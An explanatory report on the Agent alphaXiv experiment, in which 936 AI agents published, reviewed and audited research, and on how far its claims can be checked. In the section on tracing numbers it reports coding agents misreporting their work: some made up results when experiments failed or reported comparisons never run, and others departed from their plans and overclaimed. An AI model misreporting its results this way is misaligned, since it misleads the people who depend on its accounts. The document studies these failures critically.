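# The Agent alphaXiv experiment: 936 AI agents publishing and reviewing research

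## The experiment and how it was set up

Agent alphaXiv was a twelve-week experiment in automated science that ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026. The organiser was alphaXiv, a company whose website helps people find, read and discuss AI research. In the experiment, 936 AI agents wrote research papers, posted them on their own preprint server, reviewed one another's work and, in the final week, started a journal. The agents belonged to 35 laboratories, each made up of a group of human operators and the agents they ran. alphaXiv published the results on 19 November in a paper called "A Society of AI Scientists". *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) names Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv as the study's leaders and Markus Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a senior author. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) counts 43 authors. The exact dates come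 from a Chinese technology press report, 机器之心's *刚刚，alphaXiv甩出AI Agent专属预印本服务器* (2026), which also puts the number of institutions at 22.

The 936 agents produced 936 studies. Maier, Torres and 机器之心 all give both figures, so the match is probably not a misprint. The agents did not necessarily write exactly one paper each.

An agent here is a language model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a code runner and web search. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent given a research question can write a script, run it, fix any errors and run it again until it has a result or the budget runs out. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, told Zewe (2026), in *Q&A*, that most companies that offer agents use the same few models and add tools and memory around them. Two agents with different names and jobs may well share a model, and many in this experiment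 did.

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before any journal has reviewed it. In peer review, a journal editor sends the manuscript to other researchers in the field, who look for errors, ask for changes and advise the editor whether to publish. The best-known preprint server is arXiv, a free archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share their work. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its subject area and has some scholarly value, but they do not peer-review it. In Agent alphaXiv, the agents were the authors, readers and reviewers, and eventually the editors too.

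### The organisers and their interest in the result

alphaXiv is not part of arXiv, despite the name. It began as a layer on top of it. The Brown Institute's *alphaXiv* page, on a Stanford website, describes a platform where students and researchers could put questions to authors directly on arXiv papers. alphaXiv gives 2024 as its founding year and lists four founders: Ahmad, Raj Palleti, Daniel Kim and Lino Le Van. One of the two people who led the study is therefore also a founder of the company.

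Axios (2025) reported that alphaXiv raised $7 million in seed funding in November 2025, in a round led by Menlo Ventures and Haystack. SiliconANGLE's *AlphaXiv raises $7M in funding to become the GitHub of AI research* (2025) lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the other investors and describes a business that helps engineers turn new papers into working products. A partner at Menlo Ventures explained the investment by predicting that as AI automates more software work, more people will move into research and alphaXiv will supply the infrastructure.

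A preprint server for agents fits that plan closely. The day after the study appeared, 机器之心 presented the server as a newly launched alphaXiv platform where different laboratories could connect their own agents. The study therefore also demonstrates a product. That gives alphaXiv a reason to want the experiment to look large, lively and productive, and the headline numbers (936 agents, 936 studies, a journal) give that impression.

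On balance, the commercial interest seems a better reason to be wary of the framing than of the figures. Most of the 22 institutions, among which Maier names MIT, Stanford and ETH Zurich, have no product to sell here. The organisers released the full archive of manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs, so sceptics can check their account. They also reported many unflattering results, including the finding that gave Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) its headline.

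Still, the published accounts all take their figures from the organisers' own paper, so when Maier and 机器之心 agree on a number, that shows only that both read the paper correctly. The organisers published the paper, which covers twelve weeks of activity, only seven days after the experiment ended, so they must have done much of the analysis either while the agents were still working or very quickly.

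### Why AI-written papers have servers of their own

Human preprint servers were already struggling with machine-written text when the experiment began. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv counted 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

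Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those to other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026), writing for a Chinese AI news outlet. (Gault (2026) attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, which appears to be a mistake.) arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool if they disclose it and the work meets its standards. It objects to thin papers of narrow scope, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written texts that take moderators a long time to see through. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors was submitting large numbers of poor papers and using up the moderators' time.

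arXiv had been tightening its rules for a year. In autumn 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an established author to endorse them, where an academic email address had previously been enough, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. Then, from 1 October 2026, it limited every submitter in every category to two submissions per calendar month. A second limit, of three active submissions at any one time, dates from 2024 according to 闻乐, so only the monthly cap was new. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

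The cap is crude. Avasthi (2026) points out that a rejected paper still uses up one of the month's two places, and that arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. A paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can get around the cap by rotating its submitters, while a laboratory with three finished papers has to wait. Her more basic objection is that arXiv has made the pace at which science enters the record depend on how many hours its volunteers can spare. She would rather sort submissions by provenance, quickly processing papers that link their claims to data and code anyone can inspect and holding the rest for a closer look.

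None of this caused the experiment. Agent alphaXiv had already been running for six weeks when the monthly cap took effect. But a community of this kind could hardly have used arXiv. The 35 laboratories produced an average of about 27 studies each, while the October rule would have limited a single submitter to eight papers across the four calendar months that the experiment touched, even if moderators had been willing to read them.

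Others had already reached the same conclusion. AgentRxiv was an earlier shared server for research agents, and aiXiv accepts papers from both humans and machines and screens them with AI reviewers. According to Library Learning Space (2025), aiXiv held only a few dozen papers and proposals in late 2025, when most scientific publications did not welcome an AI co-author. Guowei Huang, one of its creators, said, "We should only care about quality—not who produced it." *AiraXiv* (2026) describes another platform for human and AI authors, which served as the submission system for a conference in 2025.

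These servers differ most in what, if anything, replaces a responsible human author. GenRxiv requires every paper to have a named person with a researcher ID who declares that they have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy, whatever part AI played in writing it. On MoltJournal, which Torres describes, agents submit, review and revise papers under five rules enforced by software, and they earn the right to publish by writing adequate reviews. Agent alphaXiv relied mostly on evidence rather than an author's assurance that the work was sound. Every study had to include code that runs, the raw data, and a ledger linking each number in the text to the output file it came from. These requirements, which the agents had been working under since August, are close to the provenance test Avasthi proposed for arXiv.

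### How the community grew and worked

According to Maier, the organisers expanded the experiment in three stages, from one laboratory to five and then to 35. The first, Lab 1, had 62 agents by Maier's count, more than twice the average of about 27 per laboratory.

This staged growth affects how to interpret almost any total from the experiment. Lab 1 ran the longest and used a structured pipeline for replication, repeating earlier experiments to see whether their results held. Laboratories that joined later found papers, discussions and habits already on the server, so they were not 35 independent trials of the same idea. Totals for all the agents can therefore hide a large difference between Lab 1 and the other laboratories, as they do in at least one important comparison.

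alphaXiv's team built a preprint server with a messaging space, and each laboratory connected its own agents to it. No central model directed the work. Working alone or in groups, agents took up questions within their laboratory's topic, formed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, analysed the output and wrote papers. They then posted each paper with its code, data and ledger. Agents from any laboratory could open those files, rerun the experiment, criticise it or start a new study from it.

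Agents also opened 229 chat rooms on their own initiative and exchanged about 9,500 messages in them, which is roughly ten messages per agent and 41 per room over the whole run. Human research groups of this size would send that many in a few days. The agents probably communicated mostly through papers, reviews and shared files, although a few very talkative agents and a silent majority could also produce these averages.

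The laboratories had very different equipment. Some agents ran their experiments on laptops without a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the computation in AI. Others used AMD's GPUs, and some had access to clusters of NVIDIA's B200, a GPU for large data centres. An agent on a laptop could examine a small model or reanalyse an existing dataset, but it could not train anything large or easily repeat an experiment that another laboratory had run on a cluster.

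The models varied less than the operators. About two-thirds of the agents, somewhat over 600, ran on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Models from one family tend to make similar mistakes, so a second Claude agent checking the first one's work is a weaker safeguard than a second human scientist would be. The number of operator groups, 35, is a poor measure of how many different ways of thinking were at work.

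### What the agents studied, and why small models

Claude and its counterparts did the research, and in most studies they trained, altered or probed other, much smaller language models. Maier reports that most experiments used open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download.

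That choice makes the results checkable. If an agent reports that a change in training raised a small model's test score by five points, another agent can download the same weights, run the deposited code on the deposited data and see whether it gets the same gain. The checker also needs a machine that can hold the model. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at the common two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one data-centre GPU. With a closed model, the checker has to use the developer's service, and the developer may alter or withdraw the model between the original run and the check.

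Open weights also allow experiments that require access to a model's internals, which a closed service doesn't provide. In one study that 机器之心 describes, the agents worked with the key-value cache, the working memory where a language model stores its processed version of earlier text. They deleted the entries that had originally held a given fact, then trained a small add-on to read what was left elsewhere in the cache. On lists of synthetic facts, the add-on recovered the deleted items in 83 to 94 percent of cases.

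Because of this restriction, what holds in a model of 14 billion parameters may not hold in the many times larger models that most people use. The restriction also favours the agents. Isola told Zewe that agents have had their greatest success in coding because an agent can try a solution, check the answer and try again until something works. Research on small models is similar, since experiments are cheap, feedback is quick and everything happens inside a computer. The organisers chose the kind of research where checking is easiest and agents are strongest. An agent in a chemistry laboratory that waits a week for each measurement would face a very different task, and this experiment offers little evidence about how it would do.

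Most of the work was in machine learning, including mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internals to work out how it computes its answers, and fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. The largest topic was continual learning, the problem of training a model on new tasks in sequence without losing what it learned before. 机器之心 also lists solar physics, and בליזובסקי (2026), in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, adds checks of medical studies. Agents can work on both subjects from a computer, provided that the data already exist and the work consists of analysing them.

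### What the humans did, and what "autonomous" means

Maier and Torres both call the agents autonomous, though human operators supplied the hardware, set the budgets and chose the broad research topics. According to Maier, the operators were "not supposed to" write or debug code or edit the papers. Within those bounds, the agents chose the hypothesis, designed and ran the experiment, interpreted the result and wrote it up.

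The agents had a good deal of independence, but people kept the high-level decisions about the research. If a laboratory's agents worked on solar physics, the most likely reason is that its operators assigned the subject, so the variety of topics is poor evidence that agents have wide curiosity. The agents also depended on people for money. When credits for the models ran out for a while, the referee panel of the agents' journal stopped work, and the agents could not pay for more themselves. Some readers overestimated the agents' independence. 机器之心 reports that online commenters saw in the experiment the arrival of fully autonomous science and the first stage of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

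The rule covers things a person might do during a study, such as writing code, debugging and editing papers, but it doesn't clearly cover the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts. An instruction to repeat every experiment with several random seeds, or to report failures as prominently as successes, will change hundreds of papers without anyone working on them directly. Lab 1's replication pipeline shows how much the organisation of a laboratory can matter. Any good habit found among the agents may therefore have come from an operator's set-up rather than from the agents themselves.

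The public archive can only partly show whether the operators kept to the rule. It contains the agents' manuscripts, code, reviews and chat messages. If an operator spotted a bug and typed a hint to an agent in a private session, the repaired script would look the same as one the agent had repaired alone. Proving that the operators complied would take complete logs of everything they typed, from all 35 laboratories. Without those logs, the claim rests on their word, and many of them presumably wanted their agents to do well.

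Some of the agents' mistakes support the claim that humans did not intervene. Maier mentions agents that mistook faults in their infrastructure for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A person debugging the code or carefully editing the paper would very likely have caught the mistake. This evidence applies only to the laboratories that made such errors, not to those whose papers have no obvious mistakes.

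Once the agents had written their papers, the organisers' team went through the findings, judged most of them to be incremental, and picked out some that it thought could grow into arXiv papers in their own right. The cache study and the handful of other results repeated in the press reached the public because people selected them from a very large number of findings. 机器之心 similarly concludes that the agents could pursue a question once they had it, but that people were still needed to decide which questions deserved the effort.

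## Tracing reported numbers to stored results

A language model can fill in a convincing results table without running any experiment, so readers of an agent's paper need a way to tell real results from invented ones. Agent alphaXiv's readers could use the ledger, which, according to Maier, linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their output files.

That is about 2,050 numbers per study. Few papers have so many in their text, so the ledger probably also covers appendices, large tables and the points plotted in figures. A person checking one entry a minute for eight hours a day would need 4,000 working days, so in practice only software can check the whole ledger.

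### From the abstract back to the script

In an invented example, an agent tests whether a small language model learns arithmetic better when its training examples run from easy to hard. The abstract reports a gain of 3.6 percentage points. The results table lists an accuracy of 61.2 percent with random order and 64.8 percent with easy-to-hard order, each the average of five training runs. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

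The ledger entry for 64.8 leads to an output file where the agent's test script saved the accuracy of each run: 64.1, 65.3, 64.9, 65.0 and 64.7. A checker can average these to get 64.8, confirm the 61.2 in the same way, and subtract to get the 3.6 reported in the abstract. The checker can then open the script that wrote the file and see which model the agent loaded, which questions it used and how it decided whether an answer was right.

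If the agent had mistyped a figure, kept an old one after rerunning the experiment or made one up, the checker would find a file with a different value, or no file. Selective reporting is harder to catch. An agent that trained eight models and dropped the three worst would still have five accuracies that average 64.8. It could also write an output file by hand, without running the experiment, and link to it. To rule this out, the checker needs the run log (the text a program prints as it works) or has to rerun the experiment.

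Agents working without a ledger have often misreported their own results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers, then compared each paper with the agent's stored files. Reported numbers or settings did not match the files in 5 percent of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31 percent of those by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77 percent of those by Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. Kimi Code sometimes reported results for comparison methods it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when its experiments failed.

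The Claude figure is the most relevant because most agents in the experiment ran on Claude. It comes from one earlier model, Opus 4.6, so it is at best a rough guide to what the alphaXiv agents would have done without a ledger. But it shows that producing a paper that agrees with its files is an achievement for an agent.

### The audits

Agents also audited the studies by recomputing headline findings from the saved output files. Maier reports that they reproduced every claim they tested. Agents had already audited papers' code for the Agents4Science conference, whose *Paper Submissions* list gives the result of each audit and a score for how much of the paper's work AI did.

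Maier does not say how many claims the auditors tested or how they chose them, and a perfect score means little without both facts. If a share *p* of all headline claims fail to match their files and the auditors pick *n* claims at random, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which can be taken as the highest failure rate still plausible after a perfect score. That limit is about 10 percent after 30 clean checks and 1 percent after 300.

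Even a small random audit would therefore have been informative. If 31 percent of headline claims were wrong, ten chosen at random would all be correct only about one time in forty. The 31 percent that Zhang and colleagues found for Claude Code counts papers with a mismatch anywhere, so the rate for headline claims alone was presumably lower. But the calculation applies only if the auditors chose at random. They may have started with studies whose files were complete and easy to find, which are the most likely to pass. Agents also have the most reason to double-check their headline findings, so their accuracy there doesn't show that the other 2,000 or so numbers in a typical study are correct.

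The auditors were agents themselves, but this matters less because averaging five accuracies is arithmetic, and a correct script gives the same answer whichever model wrote it. Agents are less dependable when they look for many kinds of errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well language models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best model found 99 percent of errors in papers with a single error, up from around 30 percent for the best models eighteen months earlier. Models missed more when a paper had several errors, and their stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers still needed a human check.

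### Three meanings of "reproduced"

The audits showed that the papers they covered match their saved files. People also use "reproduced" for the stronger results that rerunning the experiment gives the same file, or that the experiment measures what the paper says it measures.

Recomputing a finding from a saved file doesn't check whether the file itself is correct. To check that, someone has to train the models again, which can take hours on a GPU, while the recomputation takes seconds. The new numbers will often differ a little even if the agent did everything right, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and software libraries change between versions. In the invented study, a rerun that gave 64.5 instead of 64.8 would be no cause for concern, but one that gave 61.9 would eliminate most of the gain. Whoever does the rerun should decide beforehand how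 large a difference to accept.

An experiment can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose the arithmetic test questions were also in the training examples. The model could then recall the answers without having learned any arithmetic. The output file would contain 64.8, a rerun would give about 64.8, and every ledger entry would be in order. Only someone who read the script and looked at the data would notice the problem. Agent alphaXiv had cases like this. The agents' own journal later caught submissions whose code did not do what the paper said.

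Zhang and colleagues similarly separated papers whose numbers differed from the output files from papers that described a component missing from the code or gave settings different from those the agent used. A ledger helps with wrong numbers but can't reveal a missing component, because there is no number to link. The researchers also counted how often an agent's experiments departed from its own plan or from the paper, for instance because it never ran a promised comparison. They found such departures in 18 percent of Claude Code's papers, 21 percent of Codex's and 33 percent of Kimi Code's.

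In human research, reported numbers can also match the code's output even when the work is flawed. Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024) reports that more than 350 researchers re-examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. They computationally reproduced over 85 percent of the results but found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some of that faulty code very probably produced exactly the published numbers. When the team varied the analyses in reasonable ways, only about 70 percent of the results held.

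In a larger check of human work, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 articles from five top economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 percent) of the articles or their appendices. The agent community, whose auditors reproduced every claim they tested, seems far ahead by comparison.

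The comparison is unfair to the economists, though. Schwartz and colleagues reran the original calculations, some of them more than twenty years old, and counted discrepancies in the appendices too. The alphaXiv auditors compared headline numbers with files the agents had saved at most twelve weeks earlier. If someone reran all 936 studies in full and checked every number, some would certainly fail. Schwartz and colleagues also found that even a correctly reported number can be fragile, since removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent in 963 of 1,908 articles.

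### What the organisers released, and what they left out

Maier and Torres both call the public archive "full", but only Maier lists data among its contents. The release contains 959 paper PDFs and the agents' chats, code and traces (step-by-step records of what each agent did). It does not contain about 62 gigabytes of raw data, result archives, run logs and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). For these, the organisers published only a list of files with their checksums.

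So "full" is a fair description for readers who want to see what the agents wrote and did, but it misleads those who want to check the results. בליזובסקי reports that the agents attached raw data to every study. That may still be true, since the agents may have had files on their own server that the organisers later left out of the public release. In that case, agents could run checks during the experiment that outsiders can't run now.

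A checksum is a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. If the organisers provide one of the missing files later, anyone can compute its checksum and compare it with the published one. A match proves, for practical purposes, that nobody has altered or replaced the file since the organisers made the list.

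A checksum can't show what is in a file or whether the contents are right, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. It also can't rule out changes that someone made before the organisers computed it. An outsider can occasionally use it to confirm a rerun even though the original file is missing, because an identical file will have the same checksum. But a different timestamp or a single rounding difference changes the checksum, and the outsider couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from a trivial difference like these or a serious one.

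The missing part is small for what it supposedly holds. It has room for only two models of 14 billion parameters, at 28 gigabytes each, or 62 models of half a billion parameters, at one gigabyte each. Most of the models that the agents trained are therefore probably not in the missing files either, unless the agents saved only small add-ons to existing models. Size is also a weak reason for leaving the files out, because public data hosts carry far larger collections. Licences on some of the raw data might be a better reason.

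Evidence from political science suggests that gaps like this often prevent results from being reproduced. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI workflow to rerun studies from the field's three top journals. They fully reproduced 237 of the 251 papers for which they could get data and code, or 94 percent. Across their whole sample, the rate was 30 percent for papers from before the journals adopted a data-transparency policy and 80 percent for later ones. Missing files seem to have been the main obstacle. Machine learning studies are harder to rerun because training a model is less predictable than fitting a regression. Complete files would therefore probably not bring the agents' studies up to 94 percent, but nobody can measure the rate without them.

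### Counts that do not match

The paper covers 936 studies from 35 laboratories, while the dataset covers 926 from 34. If one laboratory with ten studies stayed out of the release, that would explain both differences. Ten is well below the average of about 27 per laboratory, but a laboratory that joined late could easily have produced so few. The organisers may also have removed studies for other reasons.

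There are 959 PDFs, 33 more than the number of studies in the dataset and 23 more than the total in the published study. Some may be revised versions of the same paper, or papers that agents withdrew.

These differences are too small to overturn any broad finding, since removing ten studies from 936 can move a percentage by about one point at most. But they make the published figures harder to check, because a small disagreement in a recomputed figure could come from the missing studies or from a mistake in the analysis. A list of the studies the organisers counted, and the PDFs that belong to each, would let readers tell which.

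### What an outsider can check

Anyone can compare the released code with the paper, even without the missing files, to check whether an experiment measures what the agent said it measured. The audits did not settle that question. The traces also help, since they may show an agent discarding runs or changing its plan halfway through.

An outsider with a suitable GPU can also rerun experiments that used public models and data, then compare the results with the paper's numbers. That won't work for studies that depend on raw data from the missing 62 gigabytes. To examine a model that an agent trained, an outsider will usually have to retrain it, and the new copy may behave differently.

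Outsiders can match a paper to its saved results only if the release includes the output file that the ledger entry leads to, and the organisers held back result archives, among other files. For some studies, then, outsiders may be unable to repeat even this kind of check, which should be the easiest and which the agents' auditors reported passing every time. To repeat the audits themselves, they would also need to know which claims the auditors tested.

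## Correcting mistakes and reporting null results

A study's claim can be wrong even when every number in the study matches its file. In Lab 1, the agents often corrected such errors themselves. Maier reports that 20 of the lab's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, 32 times in total, often within hours of posting a headline result.

The Lab 1 agents made all these corrections before formally publishing the studies, at an earlier stage than a journal retraction or the withdrawal of a preprint. 机器之心 describes the agents withdrawing their conclusions after finding errors, whereas a journal retracts a paper only after publishing it. The editors attach a notice warning readers not to rely on the paper, which may have misled other researchers for years by then. Authors can withdraw a preprint much sooner. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 new mathematics manuscripts less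 than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Correcting a claim early is easy because few others have had time to build on it, and an agent has no job or grant to lose. Human scientists often change their minds at this stage, usually in a lab meeting that no outsider attends. Lab 1's agents were unusual in doing it publicly.

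The count doesn't measure how careful the agents were. The other 42 may have made no mistakes, or made some and never noticed. Nobody can work out what share of their wrong claims the agents corrected without knowing how many they posted. An agent that fixes a headline after two hours probably should have checked it before posting.

Correcting a claim is also easier than changing the direction of a project. R&D World describes a test in which agents reviewed their own drafts using a subagent (a helper an agent starts for a particular job) and several outside reviewing tools. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents still largely failed to change direction. Maier's figures cover corrected claims, so they don't show whether Lab 1's agents were any better at abandoning a bad idea.

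### How often the hypotheses failed

About 210 of the 936 studies (22.6 percent) reported support for their main hypothesis. Positive results are more common in human journals. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel (2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

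Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, points out that either nearly all of psychology's theories are correct or its literature favours positive findings. He thinks the results of large replication projects point to the second explanation. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a share *t* of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, that their experiments detect a true effect with probability *w* (the statistical power), and that they report a false one with probability *a*. The expected share of positive results is

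*t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × *a*.

With the conventional values of 80 percent for *w* and 5 percent for *a*, the share of positive results can't exceed 80 percent even if every hypothesis is true. If 96 percent of the results in a literature are positive, then either the experiments were unusually powerful or there was a good deal of selection.

With the same values, the registered reports' 44 percent would mean that about half of their hypotheses were true, and the agents' 22.6 percent would mean that slightly under a quarter of theirs were. If the agents' experiments had only 50 percent power, the share of their hypotheses that were true would rise to 39 percent. These estimates are rough because not every agent used a significance test, and machine learning differs from psychology.

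The low share is nonetheless fairly good evidence that most agents did not rewrite their hypotheses to fit their results, because an agent that did so would have reported support almost every time. But honesty doesn't explain why the agents' share was only about half that of the registered reports. The agents may have tested less plausible ideas, which is easy to do when an experiment on a small model takes few resources, or run experiments too small to detect the effects they were looking for.

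### Whether the habits arose unprompted

Maier writes that several good habits appeared "without being imposed", including the reporting of null results (tests that did not find the effect they looked for). But Maier also writes that agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. This suggests that negative results had earned less before, and that someone changed the rule.

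Maier mentions the rule in half a sentence, without saying who set it or what the credit was. 机器之心 does not mention it at all. If the agents agreed on the rule among themselves, the phrase "without being imposed" is fair. If the organisers or a laboratory's operators introduced it, the agents were responding to an incentive they had been given, which would not show that they value null results when left alone. The result would still be useful, perhaps more useful, because a human institution could copy the incentive.

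Equal citation doesn't show this either, because agents that chose references by topic, regardless of outcome, would cite both kinds of study equally often. Comparing citation rates before and after the rule took effect would be more informative, especially if some laboratories adopted it later than others.

Research on other models gives some reason to doubt that the habit was spontaneous. For Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own preprints, producing 25,139 sets of ratings. None of the models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction of no effect, which human researchers propose more freely. Evans also examined 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that claims of no effect fell sharply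 after the release of ChatGPT.

Evans's finding doesn't contradict the 22.6 percent, because an agent can report a null result without having proposed a null hypothesis. It can predict an effect, fail to find it and say so, which is probably how most of the alphaXiv null results came about. But the finding does make outside causes, such as the equal-credit rule or a server that let agents post null results, seem a more likely explanation than a natural preference for null results.

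The case for the self-corrections is uncertain for a different reason. Maier gives their number only for Lab 1, which had a structured replication pipeline, and neither Maier nor 机器之心 quotes the instructions that Lab 1's agents received. If those instructions told agents to repeat each experiment before publishing and announce any change, the 32 corrections show that the agents followed them. Even without such instructions, the agents would have had some tendency to admit mistakes, because developers train their models to do so. The instructions and the number of corrections in the other 34 laboratories would do much to settle the question. For now, the accounts support the narrower claim that nobody had to order each correction.

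### Mistaking no evidence for evidence of no effect

The agents were much better at reporting numbers than at interpreting them. According to 机器之心, the researchers traced 23,811 statistics back to fields in the raw data, and 93.8 percent matched the stored output exactly. The rest differed mainly because of rounding, scaling or sign conventions, and the researchers found no invented values among them. But Maier reports that 68 percent of the 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. That is about 375 abstracts, or two in five of all the agents' studies if each abstract belongs to a different study.

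By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. A result may be non-significant because there is no effect, or because the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one.

Suppose an agent tests whether adding a one-line summary to each training example makes a small model more accurate. It estimates a gain of 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.0 to 4.0. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated experiments.) The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, and the agent writes, "Summaries have no effect on accuracy." But the interval also includes a gain of 4 points, which many researchers would value. The agent should have written that it did not detect an effect and that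 its data are compatible with anything from a 1-point loss to a 4-point gain.

An equivalence test can support the stronger statement. The agent must first choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 points in either direction, ideally before it sees any results. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of 2 points or more and one to rule out a loss of 2 points or more. At the 5 percent level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2.

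| | First experiment | Larger repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 95 percent interval | −1.0 to 4.0 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| 90 percent interval | −0.6 to 3.6 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Significant effect? | No | No |
| Rules out a difference of 2 points or more? | No | Yes |

The significance test gives the same result for both experiments, but only the larger one supports the claim that summaries make no difference large enough to matter. Reaching that size would take four to five times as many training runs, which is often feasible with small models. The agent could do the extra calculation in a second.

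Human researchers make the same mistake about as often. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding interpret it as the absence of an effect. Only 4 to 8 percent explicitly discuss the possibility that the study missed a real effect. None of the 599 articles stated the smallest effect its authors would care about, which an equivalence test requires.

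There are more opportunities for error in discussion sections than in abstracts. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier count by Aczel and colleagues, who found the mistake in the abstracts of 72 percent of 132 psychology articles. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* gives a similar figure for individual claims. Of 278 claims about non-significant results in abstracts, 63 percent said there was no effect, as in "The groups did not differ in their ability to follow human signals". Another 26 percent correctly said there was no *significant* difference.

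The agents' 68 percent falls between these two figures. Small differences mean little, because the boundary between a mistake and careless shorthand is vague. In about a fifth of cases, Murphy's coders initially disagreed about whether a statement was a misinterpretation, and Maier does not explain how the agents' abstracts were classified. The most likely explanation for the similarity is that language models learned to write abstracts from human ones.

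The mistake matters more among the agents, however, because so many of their studies had null results. The misread result was often a study's main finding, whereas in a journal where 96 percent of main hypotheses succeed, it usually concerns a side question. Another agent that read "no effect" in an abstract could reasonably drop a question that was still open.

The warning sign of this error is a flat statement such as "X does not affect Y" supported only by a *p*-value above 0.05. If the paper also gives a confidence interval, readers can check whether it excludes effects large enough to matter. If the paper gives neither an interval nor a smallest effect of interest, the question remains undecided.

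### Faults in the equipment

Some agents found effects that came from their experimental setup. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement, in which a model gets better by learning from its own output.

Maier does not explain how the errors ended up in the plot, but a carelessly written test script could have put them there. A test script sends questions to a model and compares each reply with the correct answer. If the service returns an error message, a careless script will mark it wrong like any other bad reply. Suppose the model answers 60 percent of questions correctly in every round, but in the fifth round the service rejects three-quarters of the requests. The script will then report an accuracy of 15 percent for that round, and the graph will show a sharp fall even though the model has not changed.

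The ledger can't catch this, because the 15 percent really is in the output file. Rerunning the script might not help either, if it sends requests just as fast and hits the same limit. The problem shows in the replies, thousands of which will be identical, empty, or far shorter than a normal answer. Unrelated experiments using the same service may also get worse at the same time. Anyone with access to the run log will usually find the error code there too.

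A few lines of code can prevent this mistake. The script should count failed requests separately, retry them, and stop without calculating an accuracy if too many still fail. The agents could certainly have written this check, but they lacked the suspicion that usually leads an experienced researcher to look at the raw output before trying to explain a sudden drop in a curve.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

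The agents' journal flagged overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion more strongly than the evidence allows, in about three-quarters of its submissions. The true rate could be lower or higher. The reviewers were also agents, and those that read only the text could not always tell a real fault from a limitation the paper had admitted. Some of the flags may concern misread null results, since a single non-significant test is not enough to conclude that no effect exists.

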